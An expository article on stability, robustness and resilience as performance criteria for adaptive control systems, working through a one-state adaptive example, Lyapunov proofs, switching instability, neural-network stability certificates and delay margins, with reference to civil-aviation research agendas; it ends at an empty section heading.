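# Stability, robustness and resilience as performance criteria for adaptive systems

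## What an adaptive system is and why it needs performance criteria

An adaptive system changes its behaviour while it runs, in response to what it measures. Examples include a radio receiver that raises its amplification when a station's signal fades and an autopilot that retunes itself as an aircraft climbs into thinner air. Engineers want to judge such systems by their stability, robustness and resilience. Stability means, roughly, that small departures from the intended behaviour stay small or die out. Robustness means that a stated requirement holds for every system or disturbance in a set fixed beforehand. Resilience is the capacity to keep or regain function after a disruption, including one that nobody designed for. People often use the three words interchangeably, but a system can have one of these qualities and lack another. Adaptation makes all three harder to establish, because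 the system may change after it is tested.

### Feedback and the adaptive law

Control engineers call the system they want to control, such as an aircraft, a chemical process or a motor, the plant. The plant's state is the set of numbers that, together with future inputs, determines how it will evolve. For an aircraft, these include its speed, attitude and rates of rotation. A controller measures what the plant is doing, compares that with what it should be doing, and computes an input, such as an angle for the ailerons. The plant responds and the controller measures again, forming a feedback loop. Disturbances, such as gusts, enter the loop from outside. Hinrichs (1963), in *Methods of Adaptive Control*, distinguished the plant from the controller on the grounds that the designer can change only the controller's characteristics.

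Every controller contains parameters, and the simplest is a gain, the number by which the controller multiplies an error to get a correction. An engineer normally picks the gain from a model of the plant and keeps it fixed, which works as long as the plant resembles the model. But the response of high-performance aircraft in the 1950s varied so widely with speed and altitude that a single gain would have confined them to a small part of their flight range. Human pilots adapted to these changes. Hinrichs describes jet pilots who, without noticing it, shook the stick slightly about one and a half times a second to keep the feel of the aircraft as its response changed.

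An adaptive controller does something similar with a second loop around the first. The inner loop corrects the plant from moment to moment. The outer loop, usually slower, uses data from the inner loop to adjust the controller's parameters, following a rule called an adaptive law. Annaswamy and Fradkov (2021), in *A Historical Perspective of Adaptive Control and Learning*, trace the engineering use of the term to a 1957 paper by Drenick and Shahbender, who defined an adaptive control system as one that monitors its own performance and adjusts its parameters toward better performance. Hinrichs added the restriction that the environment must change slowly compared with the system's own response, so that an analyst can treat the inner loop as constant at any given moment.

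The first well-known adaptive law came from Whitaker and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in 1958, and engineers still call it the MIT rule. It needs a reference model, a simulated system that responds to the pilot's commands in the way the designer would like the aircraft to respond. Subtracting the model's output from the aircraft's output gives an error, e. If θ is the parameter to adjust, the rule is

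dθ/dt = −γ e (∂e/∂θ)

The left side is the speed at which the parameter changes. The term ∂e/∂θ is the sensitivity of the error, or how much e would change if θ were slightly larger. The constant γ (gamma) is the adaptation rate, which sets how strongly the law reacts to an error. Half the squared error, e²/2, has slope e (∂e/∂θ) with respect to θ, so moving θ against that slope should make the squared error smaller. For example, if raising θ would increase a positive error, the rule lowers θ.

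The difficulty is that the sensitivity depends on the unknown plant and cannot be measured directly. Kezer, Osburn and Whitaker (1965), in the patent *Model reference adaptive control system*, approximated it by passing signals through a filter that copies the reference model, because a well-adapted aircraft behaves much like the model. They acknowledged that the approximation is poor when the aircraft is far from well adapted, but they relied on its sign, reasoning that adaptation will follow if the parameter at least moves in the right direction. They expected it to do so at signal frequencies where the outputs of the model and aircraft differ in phase by no more than 90 degrees. Their derivation also assumed constant parameters. Because the system adapts by changing its parameters, the equations contain errors whose size depends on how fast the parameters change.

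Engineers soon found that the MIT rule can make a system unstable. Annaswamy and Fradkov report that this happens especially when there is enough lag between measuring the error and making the adjustment. In the 1960s, researchers therefore began to derive adaptive laws from proofs of stability. By then, accidents and surprises had given the field a mixed reputation. The X-15 research aeroplane, one of the earliest aircraft with an adaptive controller, crashed fatally on 15 November 1967. Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky later reproduced the circumstances in simulation in *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program*. In *Failures of Adaptive Control Theory and their Resolution*, Anderson (2005) reviewed several adaptive methods whose defects, mostly unexpected instabilities, had not been apparent at first, and concluded that practitioners had good reason for their distrust.

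### An example in three equations

The smallest adaptive system that shows most of these difficulties has one state, one gain and one adaptive law:

- the plant: dx/dt = ax + u
- the controller: u = −kx
- the adaptive law: dk/dt = γx²

Here x is the state, a single number that measures how far the plant is from where it should be, such as the error in a temperature or a roll angle. The goal is x = 0. The constant a describes how the plant behaves without control. If a is positive, a departure from zero grows faster the larger it gets; if a is negative, the departure shrinks. The designer does not know the value of a, or even its sign.

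The controller applies the input u. The minus sign makes u push x towards zero, and the gain k sets how hard it pushes. Substituting the controller's equation into the plant's gives dx/dt = (a − k)x, so x moves away from zero when k is smaller than a and towards zero when k is larger. Someone who knew a would choose a k comfortably above it. The adaptive law works without knowing a by raising k whenever x differs from zero, and it never lowers k. Because the law squares x, departures of the same size in either direction raise k equally fast, and larger ones raise it much faster. The adaptation rate γ, a positive number, also affects how fast k rises. When x is 2, k rises at 2 per second if γ is 0.5 and at 20 per second if γ is 5.

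The example needs no reference model because the desired output is zero, so the error is x itself. The square appears because, in laws derived from stability proofs, each parameter changes in proportion to the error times the signal it multiplies, and here both are x.

*Distributed adaptive stabilization* (2021) describes controllers of this type, which raise a gain until it is high enough, and credits an influential early version to Byrnes and Willems. *Funnel control* (2023) treats a slightly more general plant, in which unknown constants multiply the input and the measurement. It requires only that the product of these constants be positive, so that a push acts in the expected direction. The example sets both constants to one. Researchers still work with such laws. *Global Stability Notions to Enhance the Rigor and Robustness of Adaptive Control* (2024), for example, uses the same squared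 term, together with a more elaborate controller, to study how disturbances affect an adaptive loop.

### Fixed, adaptive and learning controllers

With k held constant, the example becomes a fixed controller. Many aircraft use gain scheduling, which is between fixed and adaptive control. The controller looks up its gain in a table that engineers prepared for different speeds and altitudes. The gain changes in flight, but it doesn't depend on any measurement of how well the control is working, and someone can check every entry in the table before take-off. For this reason, Nguyen (2018) treats adaptive flight control as fundamentally different from gain scheduling in the NASA presentation *Verification and Validation Challenges for Adaptive Flight Control of Complex Autonomous Systems*.

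The word "learning" is used less consistently. For Hinrichs, an adaptive process senses the plant and adjusts itself accordingly, whereas a learning process tries different methods of control, usually at random, and gives more weight to those that succeed. Annaswamy and Fradkov use the word for accurate estimation of unknown parameters. In their sense the example adapts without learning, because k only has to become large enough, and its final value does not determine a. Conversely, a neural network that engineers train in simulation and then freeze has learned a great deal but operates as a fixed controller. Testers need to know whether the parameters will still change after the test, whatever the designers call the process.

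### Property, measure and criterion

Discussions of adaptive systems often confuse properties, measures and performance criteria. A property is something a system has or lacks. In the example, with k fixed, x either returns to zero after a small push or does not. A measure is a number, such as the longest delay between measuring x and applying u at which x still returns to zero. A performance criterion is a measure with a threshold it must meet, such as requiring that longest delay to be at least a fifth of a second.

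Proving that an adaptive system is stable does not show how stable it is, which causes difficulty in flight control. Nguyen points out that the standard method of proof, which goes back to the Russian mathematician Lyapunov, cannot predict how close the system is to instability. An engineer may therefore have a valid proof and still not know whether a little extra delay in a sensor would make the system unstable.

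A measure becomes a criterion only when someone decides what value is good enough, such as how much stability margin or how little error. That decision depends on the consequences of failure as much as on the mathematics. Kezer and his co-inventors distinguished measures from criteria. Their index of performance was the squared error added up over time, and their criterion for successful adaptation was that this total be as small as the available parameters allow. This criterion is weak because it is relative, so an aircraft with a badly damaged tail could satisfy it and still fly dangerously. Later writers have been less careful about the distinction. Nguyen lists four kinds of metric that NASA had defined for adaptive control by 2009 (stability margin, transient performance, steady-state error and control limiting) and describes metrics in general as a set of criteria.

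### The 2014 agenda for civil aviation

The request for performance criteria such as stability, robustness and resilience came from *Autonomy Research for Civil Aviation* (2014), a US National Research Council report that proposed research to let more autonomous aircraft and air traffic systems into American airspace. Its central question was how to assure that such systems, especially those with adaptive or nondeterministic software, would make aviation safer and more reliable instead of less. The report proposed eight research projects and judged four of them the most urgent and difficult. One of the four was to characterise and bound the behaviour of adaptive and nondeterministic systems over their complete life cycle. Its tasks included a call to "develop performance criteria, such as stability, robustness, and resilience" for "adaptive/nondeterministic behaviors".

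The National Research Council defined adaptive and nondeterministic systems separately. Adaptive systems can modify their behaviour in response to their external environment. They learn from real or simulated experience, so their response to the same inputs varies over time. Nondeterministic systems "will not always respond in precisely the same way" to identical inputs, because of random influences from inside or outside the system. They "may or may not be adaptive".

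As the example shows, a system can be adaptive without being nondeterministic. If it starts twice from the same x and the same k, with no disturbance, it follows the same path both times. A tester who records only x may think it erratic, because k rose between Monday and Friday and the same x now produces a stronger push. Recording k as well explains the difference. By contrast, a route planner that draws candidate routes at random and picks the best is nondeterministic even if its program never changes. Nguyen notes that designers can in theory keep an adaptive flight controller deterministic, for instance by not starting a neural network from random weights, but that turbulence and noise bring the randomness back in practice. The committee's definition includes that kind of randomness. Taken literally, it makes even a fixed autopilot nondeterministic in gusty air, unless the tester counts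 the gusts as inputs.

Both kinds of behaviour make the usual way of testing less reliable. Engineers test avionics by running a large set of scripts that cover the expected inputs and configurations, and checking each output. This method assumes that a given input has a predictable output, within measurement error. In an adaptive system the correct output changes over time, and in a nondeterministic one the output can vary when the same test is repeated. The committee saw a tension between the benefits of such software and the requirement to test it. It did not expect faster computers to remove that tension, because the possible combinations of inputs, outputs and configurations grow exponentially. Even in the three-equation example, passing every script with k at 2 shows little about how the loop will behave with k at 200, a value the adaptive law may reach.

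The committee expected adaptation to be valuable enough to justify new methods of verification. It proposed to evaluate adaptive systems by whether they consistently produce an acceptable outcome across a representative set of conditions, even when individual results do not repeat. When testers cannot compare each output with a single correct one, they need performance criteria that define what is acceptable, and designers need the same criteria to work towards. The National Research Council wanted criteria for every level, from basic flight performance to onboard decisions and air traffic management, along with tools for weighing one criterion against another. It also doubted the models then in use, which often assume linear behaviour and normally distributed errors and so miss much of what a complex system may do.

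The committee's criteria cover the range of missions a system may fly, its stability margins, its robustness to uncertainty and its resilience to unforeseen events, but they set no required level for any of these. Four years later, Nguyen quoted the committee's request as still open and put the lack of design requirements first among the gaps between adaptive flight control and certification. At that time, no adaptive flight control software had been certified for commercial airspace.

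### What the field still asked for in 2025

A task force of the American Institute of Aeronautics and Astronautics (AIAA), a professional society, surveyed the field again in *Autonomous Aerospace Systems Research & Development Priorities* (2025). The report covers autonomy on board single air and space vehicles and names safety assurance and the training of engineers as the two most critical challenges. Progress since 2014 looks uneven. The task force says researchers have made strides in assuring the stability, robustness and convergence of autonomous control, partly through mathematical certificates. It asks for more work on all of these and for similar assurance of perception, the part of a system that interprets sensor data. It also says that metrics for resilience still need to be developed, especially where autonomy relies on AI.

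The AIAA task force also questions the usual measure of risk, which combines the severity of a failure with its probability. Severity is fairly easy to apply to autonomous systems. Probability works for a pump or a bearing, because engineers can measure the mean time between failures, but it works much less well for software, even when the software is deterministic. A neural network controller may act randomly during training but, once trained, always give the same response to the same state. A slightly different state may still produce a drastically different response, so a good result in one state guarantees little about similar states. The task force recommends managing risk rather than trying to prove safety, and judging each verification procedure by how much assurance it provides for its cost. It thinks autonomous systems probably need a different risk metric, but concedes that no general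 one may exist, in which case engineers would have to define a separate metric for each way of building the autonomy.

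## Stability: whether departures stay small

Stability has the oldest and most exact theory of the three criteria. It concerns a single system, and in most of the theory the intended behaviour is an equilibrium, a state the system stays in if nothing disturbs it. In the definitions below, the equilibrium is at x = 0 and |x| is the size of a departure from it. When the state consists of several numbers, |x| is the length of the vector they form.

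### Four definitions

An equilibrium is stable in the sense of Lyapunov if

for every ε > 0 there is a δ > 0 such that |x(0)| < δ implies |x(t)| < ε for all t ≥ 0.

The departure stays within any limit one cares to name, provided it starts small enough. A frictionless pendulum hanging straight down has this property, since a light tap makes it swing slightly for ever. It never comes to rest, though, so engineers usually want asymptotic stability, which adds a second condition:

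there is an r > 0 such that |x(0)| < r implies x(t) → 0 as t → ∞.

Small departures then stay small and also die out, as they do when the pendulum has friction. Both conditions are necessary because a state can make a very large excursion before returning to zero.

Bounded-input bounded-output stability ignores the state and looks only at the input u and the output y. It requires that, when the system starts from rest,

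if |u(t)| ≤ M for all t, then |y(t)| ≤ N for all t, where N depends only on M.

A system is bounded-input, bounded-output (BIBO) stable if every bounded input produces a bounded output. Neither this property nor Lyapunov stability implies the other. In the system dx/dt = u, with x as the output, x stays where it is when u is zero, so the equilibrium is Lyapunov stable, but a constant nonzero input makes x grow without limit. Conversely, a system with dx₁/dt = −x₁ + u, dx₂/dt = x₂ and output x₁ is BIBO stable but not Lyapunov stable. Its output stays bounded for every bounded input, while x₂ grows exponentially from any nonzero start, which a tester who records only the output will not see.

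Input-to-state stability covers the starting state and an outside disturbance d together. Serrani (2022), in *Lecture Notes on Nonlinear and Adaptive Control of Advanced Aerospace Systems*, defines it by two bounds:

|x(t)| ≤ max{p(|x(0)|), q(D)} for all t ≥ 0, and lim sup |x(t)| ≤ q(lim sup |d(t)|).

Here D is the largest size the disturbance reaches, lim sup is the largest size that a signal keeps coming back to in the long run, and p and q are increasing functions that equal zero at zero. The starting state and the disturbance together limit the size of the state, and eventually that limit depends only on the disturbance. A system with this property is asymptotically stable from every starting state when d is zero, but the reverse does not hold. In dx/dt = −x + xd, the state decays exponentially when d is zero, but a constant d of 2 turns the equation into dx/dt = x, and any nonzero state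 grows without limit.

### Lyapunov's method and the measures of stability

Checking these definitions directly would require solving the system's equations from every starting state. Lyapunov's method avoids this by using a function V of the state that, like stored energy, is zero at the equilibrium and positive everywhere else nearby. If V never increases along any path of the system, the equilibrium is stable. If V strictly decreases everywhere except at the equilibrium, the equilibrium is asymptotically stable. The chain rule gives the rate of change of V directly from the system's equations.

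The system dx/dt = −x + x³ has an equilibrium at x = 0. If V = x²/2, then dV/dt = x(dx/dt) = −x²(1 − x²), which is negative for every nonzero x between −1 and 1. Every path that starts in that interval therefore converges to zero, while paths that start below −1 or above 1 diverge. The interval is the basin of attraction, the set of starting states from which the system converges to the equilibrium.

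Here V gives the basin exactly. With more state variables, the estimate is usually too small. The engineer looks for the largest c such that V decreases throughout the region where V ≤ c, because a path cannot leave that region without V rising. *Learning neural controllers for nonlinear systems from data* (2026) uses this method for a controller that holds an iron ball at a set height. V also decreases at many states outside the guaranteed region, and the paper takes this as a sign that the true basin is larger. This does not prove that it is, because a path starting at one of those states may reach others where V increases.

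Other measures describe how fast a departure grows or shrinks. Close to an equilibrium, most systems behave like a linear one, dx/dt = Ax, where A is a matrix. The eigenvalues of A, which may be complex numbers, give the rates for the separate components of the motion. If all of them have negative real parts, the equilibrium is asymptotically stable, and the real part nearest zero sets the long-run decay rate. For the iron ball, that real part is −7.48, so a small departure eventually shrinks roughly like e^(−7.48t).

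Eigenvalues do not describe the path a system takes as it recovers. Settling time is the time after which the departure stays within a chosen tolerance. Overshoot is how far a response goes past its target; for a system recovering from a push, the comparable measure is how far the departure grows beyond its initial size. Settling time can rank controllers differently from the size of the region that paths provably never leave. *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (Wei, Krishnamurthy and Khorrami, 2026) compares three controllers for an upright pendulum. This region covered 23 per cent of the states under study for a standard linear controller, 29 per cent for an earlier neural method, and 72 to 75 per cent for the new method. The earlier neural method settled fastest, in 8.5 seconds on average, against 9.7 for the new method and 11.4 for the linear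 controller.

The last measure is the input-to-state gain, the factor by which a lasting disturbance reappears in the state. Suppose that k in the three-equation example is fixed at a value above a, and that a disturbance d enters the plant, so that dx/dt = (a − k)x + d. Then

|x(t)| ≤ e^(−(k−a)t) |x(0)| + D/(k − a).

The first term decays to zero and the second remains, so the gain is 1/(k − a). *Scalable Synthesis and Verification of String Stable Neural Certificates for Interconnected Systems* (2025) derives a bound of the same form for discrete-time systems. If V loses a fraction ε of its value at each step and the disturbance adds at most ψ times its own size, then V ends up no larger than ψ/ε times the largest disturbance. With ψ = 1 and ε = 0.1, the bound is ten times the largest disturbance.

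A higher k makes the simple example look better by all these measures. But a real loop also contains delay, and raising the gain reduces how much delay the loop can tolerate.

### A stability proof for the adaptive example

When k adapts, the state becomes the pair (x, k), with dx/dt = (a − k)x and dk/dt = γx². Every pair with x = 0 is an equilibrium because both rates are then zero.

Choose any number k* greater than a. It is a gain that would work if the controller used it from the start. The designer does not need its value, only the fact that such a number exists. Now let

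V = x²/2 + (k − k*)²/(2γ).

The first term measures the error in the plant, and the second measures how far the gain is from k*. Along any path,

dV/dt = x(dx/dt) + ((k − k*)/γ)(dk/dt)
= (a − k)x² + (k − k*)x²
= (a − k*)x².

The changing gain k cancels out because the adaptive law contains exactly x². Since k* is greater than a, the result is never positive, so V never increases. In proofs of this kind, the form of the law is chosen to produce such a cancellation. The older MIT rule was based only on the squared error, which Annaswamy and Fradkov observe is, in hindsight, a partial Lyapunov function.

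Since V cannot exceed its starting value, both x and k stay bounded. Since k also never falls, it must settle at some final value. Proving that x tends to zero takes another step, because dV/dt is zero whenever x is zero, so V may stop decreasing well before it reaches zero. Integrating the adaptive law over all time shows that the integral of x² equals the total rise in k divided by γ, which is finite. A finite integral alone would still allow x² to keep spiking forever if the spikes narrowed fast enough. But by Barbalat's lemma, a function with a finite integral tends to zero if it is uniformly continuous, which means roughly that it cannot change arbitrarily fast. The function x² meets this condition because x and k are bounded, and therefore so is dx/dt. Serrani uses a V of the same form to prove convergence for a plant that follows a reference model.

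The example is simple enough to yield exact numbers as well. Along every path the quantity γx² + (k − a)² stays constant, as differentiating it confirms. If the system starts at x₀ and k₀, with x₀ not zero, the final gain is therefore

a + √((k₀ − a)² + γx₀²).

Suppose a is 1, x starts at 2 and k starts at 0. With γ = 0.5, x peaks at 2.45 and falls below 0.1 after 2.6 seconds, and k settles at 2.73. With γ = 5, x peaks at 2.05 and falls below 0.1 after 0.86 seconds, and k settles at 5.58.

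The final gain does not determine a. With γ = 1 and k starting at zero, a plant with a = 1 that starts at x = 1.73 ends with a gain of 3, and so does a plant with a = −1 that starts at x = 3.87, even though the second plant needs no control.

The convergence of x to zero from every start also does not make every equilibrium stable. Suppose that a is 1, γ is 1, and the loop is at rest with x and k both zero. A push of 0.001 makes x grow to about 1 before k has risen enough to bring it back. A push of one millionth also makes x grow to about 1, but more slowly. No limit δ on the size of the push keeps x below 0.5, so the equilibrium is unstable. Slower adaptation raises the peak, to about 10 when γ is 0.01. The instability is consistent with the Lyapunov calculation, in which (a − k*)x² is positive when k* is less than a.

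Equilibria with k above a are stable but not asymptotically stable, because each disturbance leaves k slightly higher. A long quiet period does not show whether an adaptive loop is at a stable or an unstable equilibrium.

### When adaptation finds the true parameters

Serrani uses a plant with one state that has to follow a reference model to show that whether an adaptive controller learns the correct gains depends on the command. The controller has two adjustable gains, one multiplying the measured output y and the other multiplying the command r. Exactly one pair of values makes the plant match the model. If the command is constant and the model is scaled to reproduce it, the output settles at the same constant. The two gains then multiply equal numbers, so an error in one can cancel an opposite error in the other. The tracking error goes to zero, but the gains can settle at wrong values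 anywhere along a line.

When the command is a cosine, the model's output lags behind it. The two gains then multiply signals that rise and fall at different times. Constant errors in the gains cannot cancel at every moment unless both are zero, so both gains converge to their correct values.

The general condition is persistent excitation. Let φ be the vector of signals that multiply the unknown parameters, here (y, r). The condition requires fixed positive numbers T and κ such that

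∫ φ(τ)φ(τ)ᵀ dτ ≥ κI, integrating from t to t + T, for every t ≥ 0,

where I is the identity matrix. Within every window of length T, the signals must vary enough to expose an error in any combination of the parameters. A burst of activity at the start is not enough. For a constant command r₀, φ settles at (r₀, r₀), and the integral gives zero for the combination in which the two errors are equal and opposite. For a cosine command at one radian per second, and a model with a time constant of one second, the smallest eigenvalue of the integral over a full period is about 0.6, so the condition holds.

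Serrani's notes show that when φ depends only on time and the rest of the loop meets the usual assumptions, the tracking error and the parameter errors together decay exponentially under persistent excitation. This exponential decay also ensures that the system tolerates sufficiently small disturbances, which convergence of the tracking error alone does not. In the three-equation example, φ is x itself, so successful control drives φ to zero and removes the excitation that learning requires.

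Control and learning therefore compete. Annaswamy and Fradkov recount that in the 1960s Feldbaum called the combination dual control, in which the input has to probe the plant to learn about it but also be cautious to keep it steady. Too much of either interferes with the other. The jet pilots in Hinrichs's account supplied their own excitation by shaking their sticks to keep the feel of the aircraft.

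### Why checking each frozen parameter value is not enough

A natural way to test an adaptive controller is to freeze its parameters at many values and check that the loop is stable at each. The method fails when the parameters move quickly. Consider two linear systems, which might be the same loop at two settings of its controller:

- System A: dx₁/dt = −0.1x₁ + x₂ and dx₂/dt = −4x₁ − 0.1x₂
- System B: dx₁/dt = −0.1x₁ + 4x₂ and dx₂/dt = −x₁ − 0.1x₂

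Both have the eigenvalues −0.1 ± 2i, so each is asymptotically stable and its state spirals slowly into the origin. The spiral is twice as long in the x₂ direction as in the x₁ direction under A, and the other way round under B.

From (1, 0), running A for 0.785 seconds, a quarter of a turn, moves the state to (0, −1.85). Switching to B for another quarter turn moves it to (−3.42, 0). Each 1.57-second cycle multiplies the distance from the origin by 3.42, so after five cycles the distance is about 467. Over the same time, either system alone would have reduced the distance to 0.46.

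Each system has its own Lyapunov function, 4x₁² + x₂² for A and x₁² + 4x₂² for B. During the first quarter turn, A's function falls from 4 to 3.42 while B's rises from 1 to 13.7. If a single V decreased under both systems, stability would hold under arbitrary switching, but no such V exists here. Slow switching can also ensure stability. Under either system, the distance from the origin never exceeds 2e^(−0.1t) times its starting value, so waiting more than 6.9 seconds after each switch guarantees that the state is closer to the origin by the next one. Hinrichs's requirement that the environment change slowly compared with the system's own response served a similar purpose.

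Frozen tests can also reject an adaptive system that works. With a = 1 and k starting at 0, the three-equation example would fail such a test at every gain below 1, yet its adaptive loop brings x to zero. The proof above avoids both mistakes because its V includes x and k together.

### Certificates for neural-network controllers

The proof for the example took three lines because a suitable V was already known. No general method exists for finding one, and the search is harder when the controller is a neural network. Since about 2019 researchers have trained a second neural network to serve as V. *Learned Lyapunov Shielding for Adaptive Control* (2026) credits Chang and colleagues with popularising the idea of learning V and the controller together.

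The procedure usually runs in a loop. A training program adjusts the network until V is positive and decreasing at a sample of states. A verifier, a program that checks whole regions rather than single points, then searches a chosen region for a state where the conditions fail. If it finds one, the state goes into the training data and the loop repeats. If the verifier proves that none exists, V is a certificate. Some designs leave less to verify by building a condition into the network's structure, as *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions* (2026) does for positivity.

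How large a system this can handle depends on how strong the evidence must be. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling*, used three grades of evidence: a formal proof, a failed search for counterexamples, and a sample of simulated paths. Wei and colleagues added disturbances to the problem and sped up the proof with bounds on how sharply the networks can curve. Yarbrough, Wayment and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperlyve*, divided the state space into pieces on which V is flat and checked them in parallel.

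| Work | System with a neural controller | States | Result | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Pole balanced on a cart | 4 | Proof that paths enter a small set round the equilibrium | 21 hours |
| Li and colleagues | Quadrotor in a vertical plane | 6 | Proof that paths cannot leave a certain set | 58 hours |
| Li and colleagues | Quadrotor in three dimensions | 12 | No proof; over a million sampled paths converged | not given |
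| Wei and colleagues | Quadrotor in a vertical plane | 6 | Proof that paths end near the equilibrium despite small disturbances | 5 to 8 minutes |
| Wei and colleagues | Robot arm with four joints | 8 | Same, for small disturbances | 5 to 10 hours |
| Yarbrough and colleagues | Pendulum | 2 | Proof of convergence, except in a tiny box round the equilibrium | 11 seconds |
| Yarbrough and colleagues | Robot arm with two joints | 4 | Same | 53 minutes |

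The times are only a rough guide, since the teams used different computers, networks and regions. For the quadrotor, which has 12 state variables, a longer search often still found points where V failed its conditions, even though all the sampled paths converged. So formal proof for neural controllers has reached systems with about eight state variables.

Larger systems can be certified when there is no neural controller. Yarbrough and colleagues took 77 seconds to certify a ten-state model of an epidemic spreading through a network. *From Data to Global Asymptotic Stability of Unknown Large-Scale Networks* (2025) reports results for up to 2,000 states, obtained by finding an input-to-state Lyapunov function for each part of a network and combining these functions. This method requires the equations to be polynomial and the parts to influence one another weakly enough. Yarbrough and colleagues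 also proved that checking a piecewise flat V of the kind they use is co-NP-complete, so every known method can take exponentially long in the worst case.

Each certificate also depends on assumptions, first of all that its mathematical model of the system is correct. In one benchmark of *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026), the model is itself an approximation, a small neural network trained to imitate the motion of a quadrotor. Wei and colleagues allow for disturbances, but the designer must know a bound on them in advance. For their quadrotor, they assumed that wind causes a sideways acceleration of at most 0.003 metres per second squared, about a three-thousandth of gravity.

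The proofs also cover only a limited region, which for the same quadrotor is within 0.4 metres of the target horizontally and 0.3 metres vertically. Even if V decreases everywhere in a box, a path can still leave it. In one of the test systems of Yarbrough and colleagues, dx₁/dt = −x₁ + x₁x₂ and dx₂/dt = −x₂, a path that starts at the corner (10, 10) of the smaller box leaves at once because x₁ is growing at 90 per second. For a system known only inside the box, the guarantee of convergence would apply to the largest set of the form V ≤ c that fits inside it.

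Close to the equilibrium, V is almost flat, so rounding errors can affect whether it appears to rise or fall. Most verifiers therefore leave out a small neighbourhood around the equilibrium. Yarbrough and colleagues exclude a box that extends only a millionth of a unit from the equilibrium in each direction. Wei and colleagues exclude a ball of radius 0.12 for the quadrotor, mainly because a persistent disturbance prevents the state from settling exactly. They prove ultimate boundedness, which means that after some time the departure stays below a fixed size. *Region of Attraction Estimate Learning and Verification for Nonlinear Systems* (2025) calls the gap near the equilibrium a common limitation and presents a method that covers it, but higher-dimensional systems remain difficult.

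All the proofs in the table assume that the network's weights are fixed, which is the most restrictive assumption for adaptive systems. If the weights keep changing in operation, they become part of the state, as k did in the example. The controller that Yarbrough and colleagues certified for the two-joint arm has four layers of 64 neurons. A fully connected network of that size has about 13,000 weights and biases, so the verifier would have to handle about 13,000 states instead of four. Re-certifying the network after each update would not be enough, for the reason shown in the switching example.

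Researchers have formally verified adaptive controllers on a smaller scale. *Bounded Verification of Adaptive Flight Control Systems* (Tiwari, 2010) verifies a flight controller that follows a reference model. It fixes the general form of the assumptions and guarantees, then uses a computer algebra program to find values that make them true. Such proofs rely on adaptive laws with a simple known form, like the one in the example.

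## Robustness: whether a requirement holds across a set of possible systems

The stability results above apply to one set of equations with fixed constants, but a real plant never matches its equations exactly. For example, an aircraft grows lighter as it burns fuel, and its sensors and computers add small delays that the model may leave out. Robustness is about whether a requirement still holds despite such differences.

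A claim of robustness needs a property, a system, and an uncertainty set, which is the collection of plants, parameter values or disturbances that the claim covers. In the three-equation example without delay and with the gain k held at 10, x returns to zero for every a between 1 and 5. This claim becomes false if the set extends to a = 12 or if k is held at 4 instead, because a can then exceed k. It also becomes false if the property is stricter, for example that a lasting disturbance of size D must leave x no larger than D/8 in the long run. The long-run bound is D/(10 − a), so this stricter property holds only when a is at most 2.

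Proverbio, Katz and Giordano (2025) point out in *Robustness and resilience of dynamical networks in biology and epidemiology* that control theory assumes the uncertainty set in advance. This matters because any asymptotically stable fixed linear loop tolerates some small change in its constants, so a designer who could choose the set after the test could call any such loop robust. In one of their examples, a gene activates its own production. The equation has one equilibrium when production is weak or strong, and three when its strength is between about 1.8 and 2.6. Having a single equilibrium is therefore a robust property if the strength can be anything from 0 to 1.5, but not if it can reach 2.

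### Robust stability, robust performance and structural properties

Robust stability means that every system in the set is stable. Robust performance means that every system in the set also meets some further requirement, such as a limit on error or settling time. With k at 10, the example is stable for every a from 1 to 9.5, but a lasting disturbance shifts x by 1/(10 − a) times its size, which is 0.11 times at a = 1 and 2 times at a = 9.5. A designer who checked performance only at a = 1, and only stability elsewhere, would miss this eighteenfold increase in error.

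Some properties need no numerical limits at all. Proverbio and colleagues call a property structural if it holds for a whole family of systems described only in qualitative terms, such as which variable promotes or inhibits which. Consider two chemical species that both decay, where species 1 promotes species 2 and species 2 inhibits species 1:

dx₁/dt = −px₁ − qx₂ and dx₂/dt = rx₁ − sx₂, with p, q, r and s all positive.

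The eigenvalues have a negative sum, −(p + s), and a positive product, ps + qr, so both have negative real parts whatever the four rates are. However, a structural test gives only a yes or a no, and a no does not show how many members of the family fail. The analyst then has to go back to a bounded set and look for the worst case, or estimate the probability of failure.

In the adaptive example, the convergence of x to zero is a structural property, since the Lyapunov proof holds for every a and every positive γ. With a fixed gain of 10, convergence fails when a exceeds 10. But the proof covers only loops without delay, whereas an engineer can calculate exactly how much delay the fixed loop tolerates.

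### Gain, phase and delay margins

An engineer can test a given uncertainty set or look for the largest set of a certain shape that leaves the loop stable. The size of that largest set is a margin. The gain margin is the range of factors by which the loop's gain can change without making the loop unstable. The phase margin is the largest timing shift at any frequency, in degrees of a cycle, that leaves the loop stable. The delay margin is the longest extra delay that does so.

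In *An Introduction to Disk Margins*, Seiler, Packard and Gahinet (2020) analyze a loop with three state variables. Its gain can rise by a factor of 3.6 before the loop becomes unstable, and its phase margin is 29.1 degrees at a frequency of 1.78 radians per second. A delay of T seconds shifts a sine wave of frequency ω by ωT radians, so 29.1 degrees, or 0.508 radians, corresponds to a delay of 0.29 seconds.

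The delay margin of the running example follows directly from its equations. Hold k fixed and suppose that the controller acts on a measurement T seconds old:

dx/dt = ax(t) − kx(t − T).

At the edge of instability, x neither grows nor decays but oscillates steadily at some frequency ω. Substituting such an oscillation into the equation gives two conditions,

a = k cos(ωT) and ω = k sin(ωT).

Squaring and adding them gives ω = √(k² − a²), and the cosine condition then gives the critical delay,

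T = arccos(a/k) / √(k² − a²).

If k is larger than the absolute value of a, the loop is stable for any delay shorter than the delay margin and unstable for any longer one. The delay margin is the phase margin in radians divided by the frequency at which it applies. For a = 1 and k = 10, the phase margin is 84 degrees at 9.95 radians per second, so the delay margin is 0.148 seconds.

Without delay, any gain k above a stabilizes the system. With a delay of 0.1 seconds, the gain also has an upper limit, about 15.1 for a = 1 and 12.7 for a = 5. At a = 1 and k = 15.1, x oscillates about 2.4 times a second without dying out. For a given gain, the critical delay gets shorter as a rises, so the largest a in the set is the worst case. An engineer who knows only that a lies between 1 and 5, and that the delay is 0.1 seconds, must choose a gain between 5 and 12.7.

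Some uncertainty sets are too large for any fixed gain. As k decreases towards a, the critical delay rises but never exceeds 1/a. So with a delay of 0.1 seconds, no choice of k stabilises a plant whose a is 10 or more, though a different kind of controller might.

### Gain and phase together

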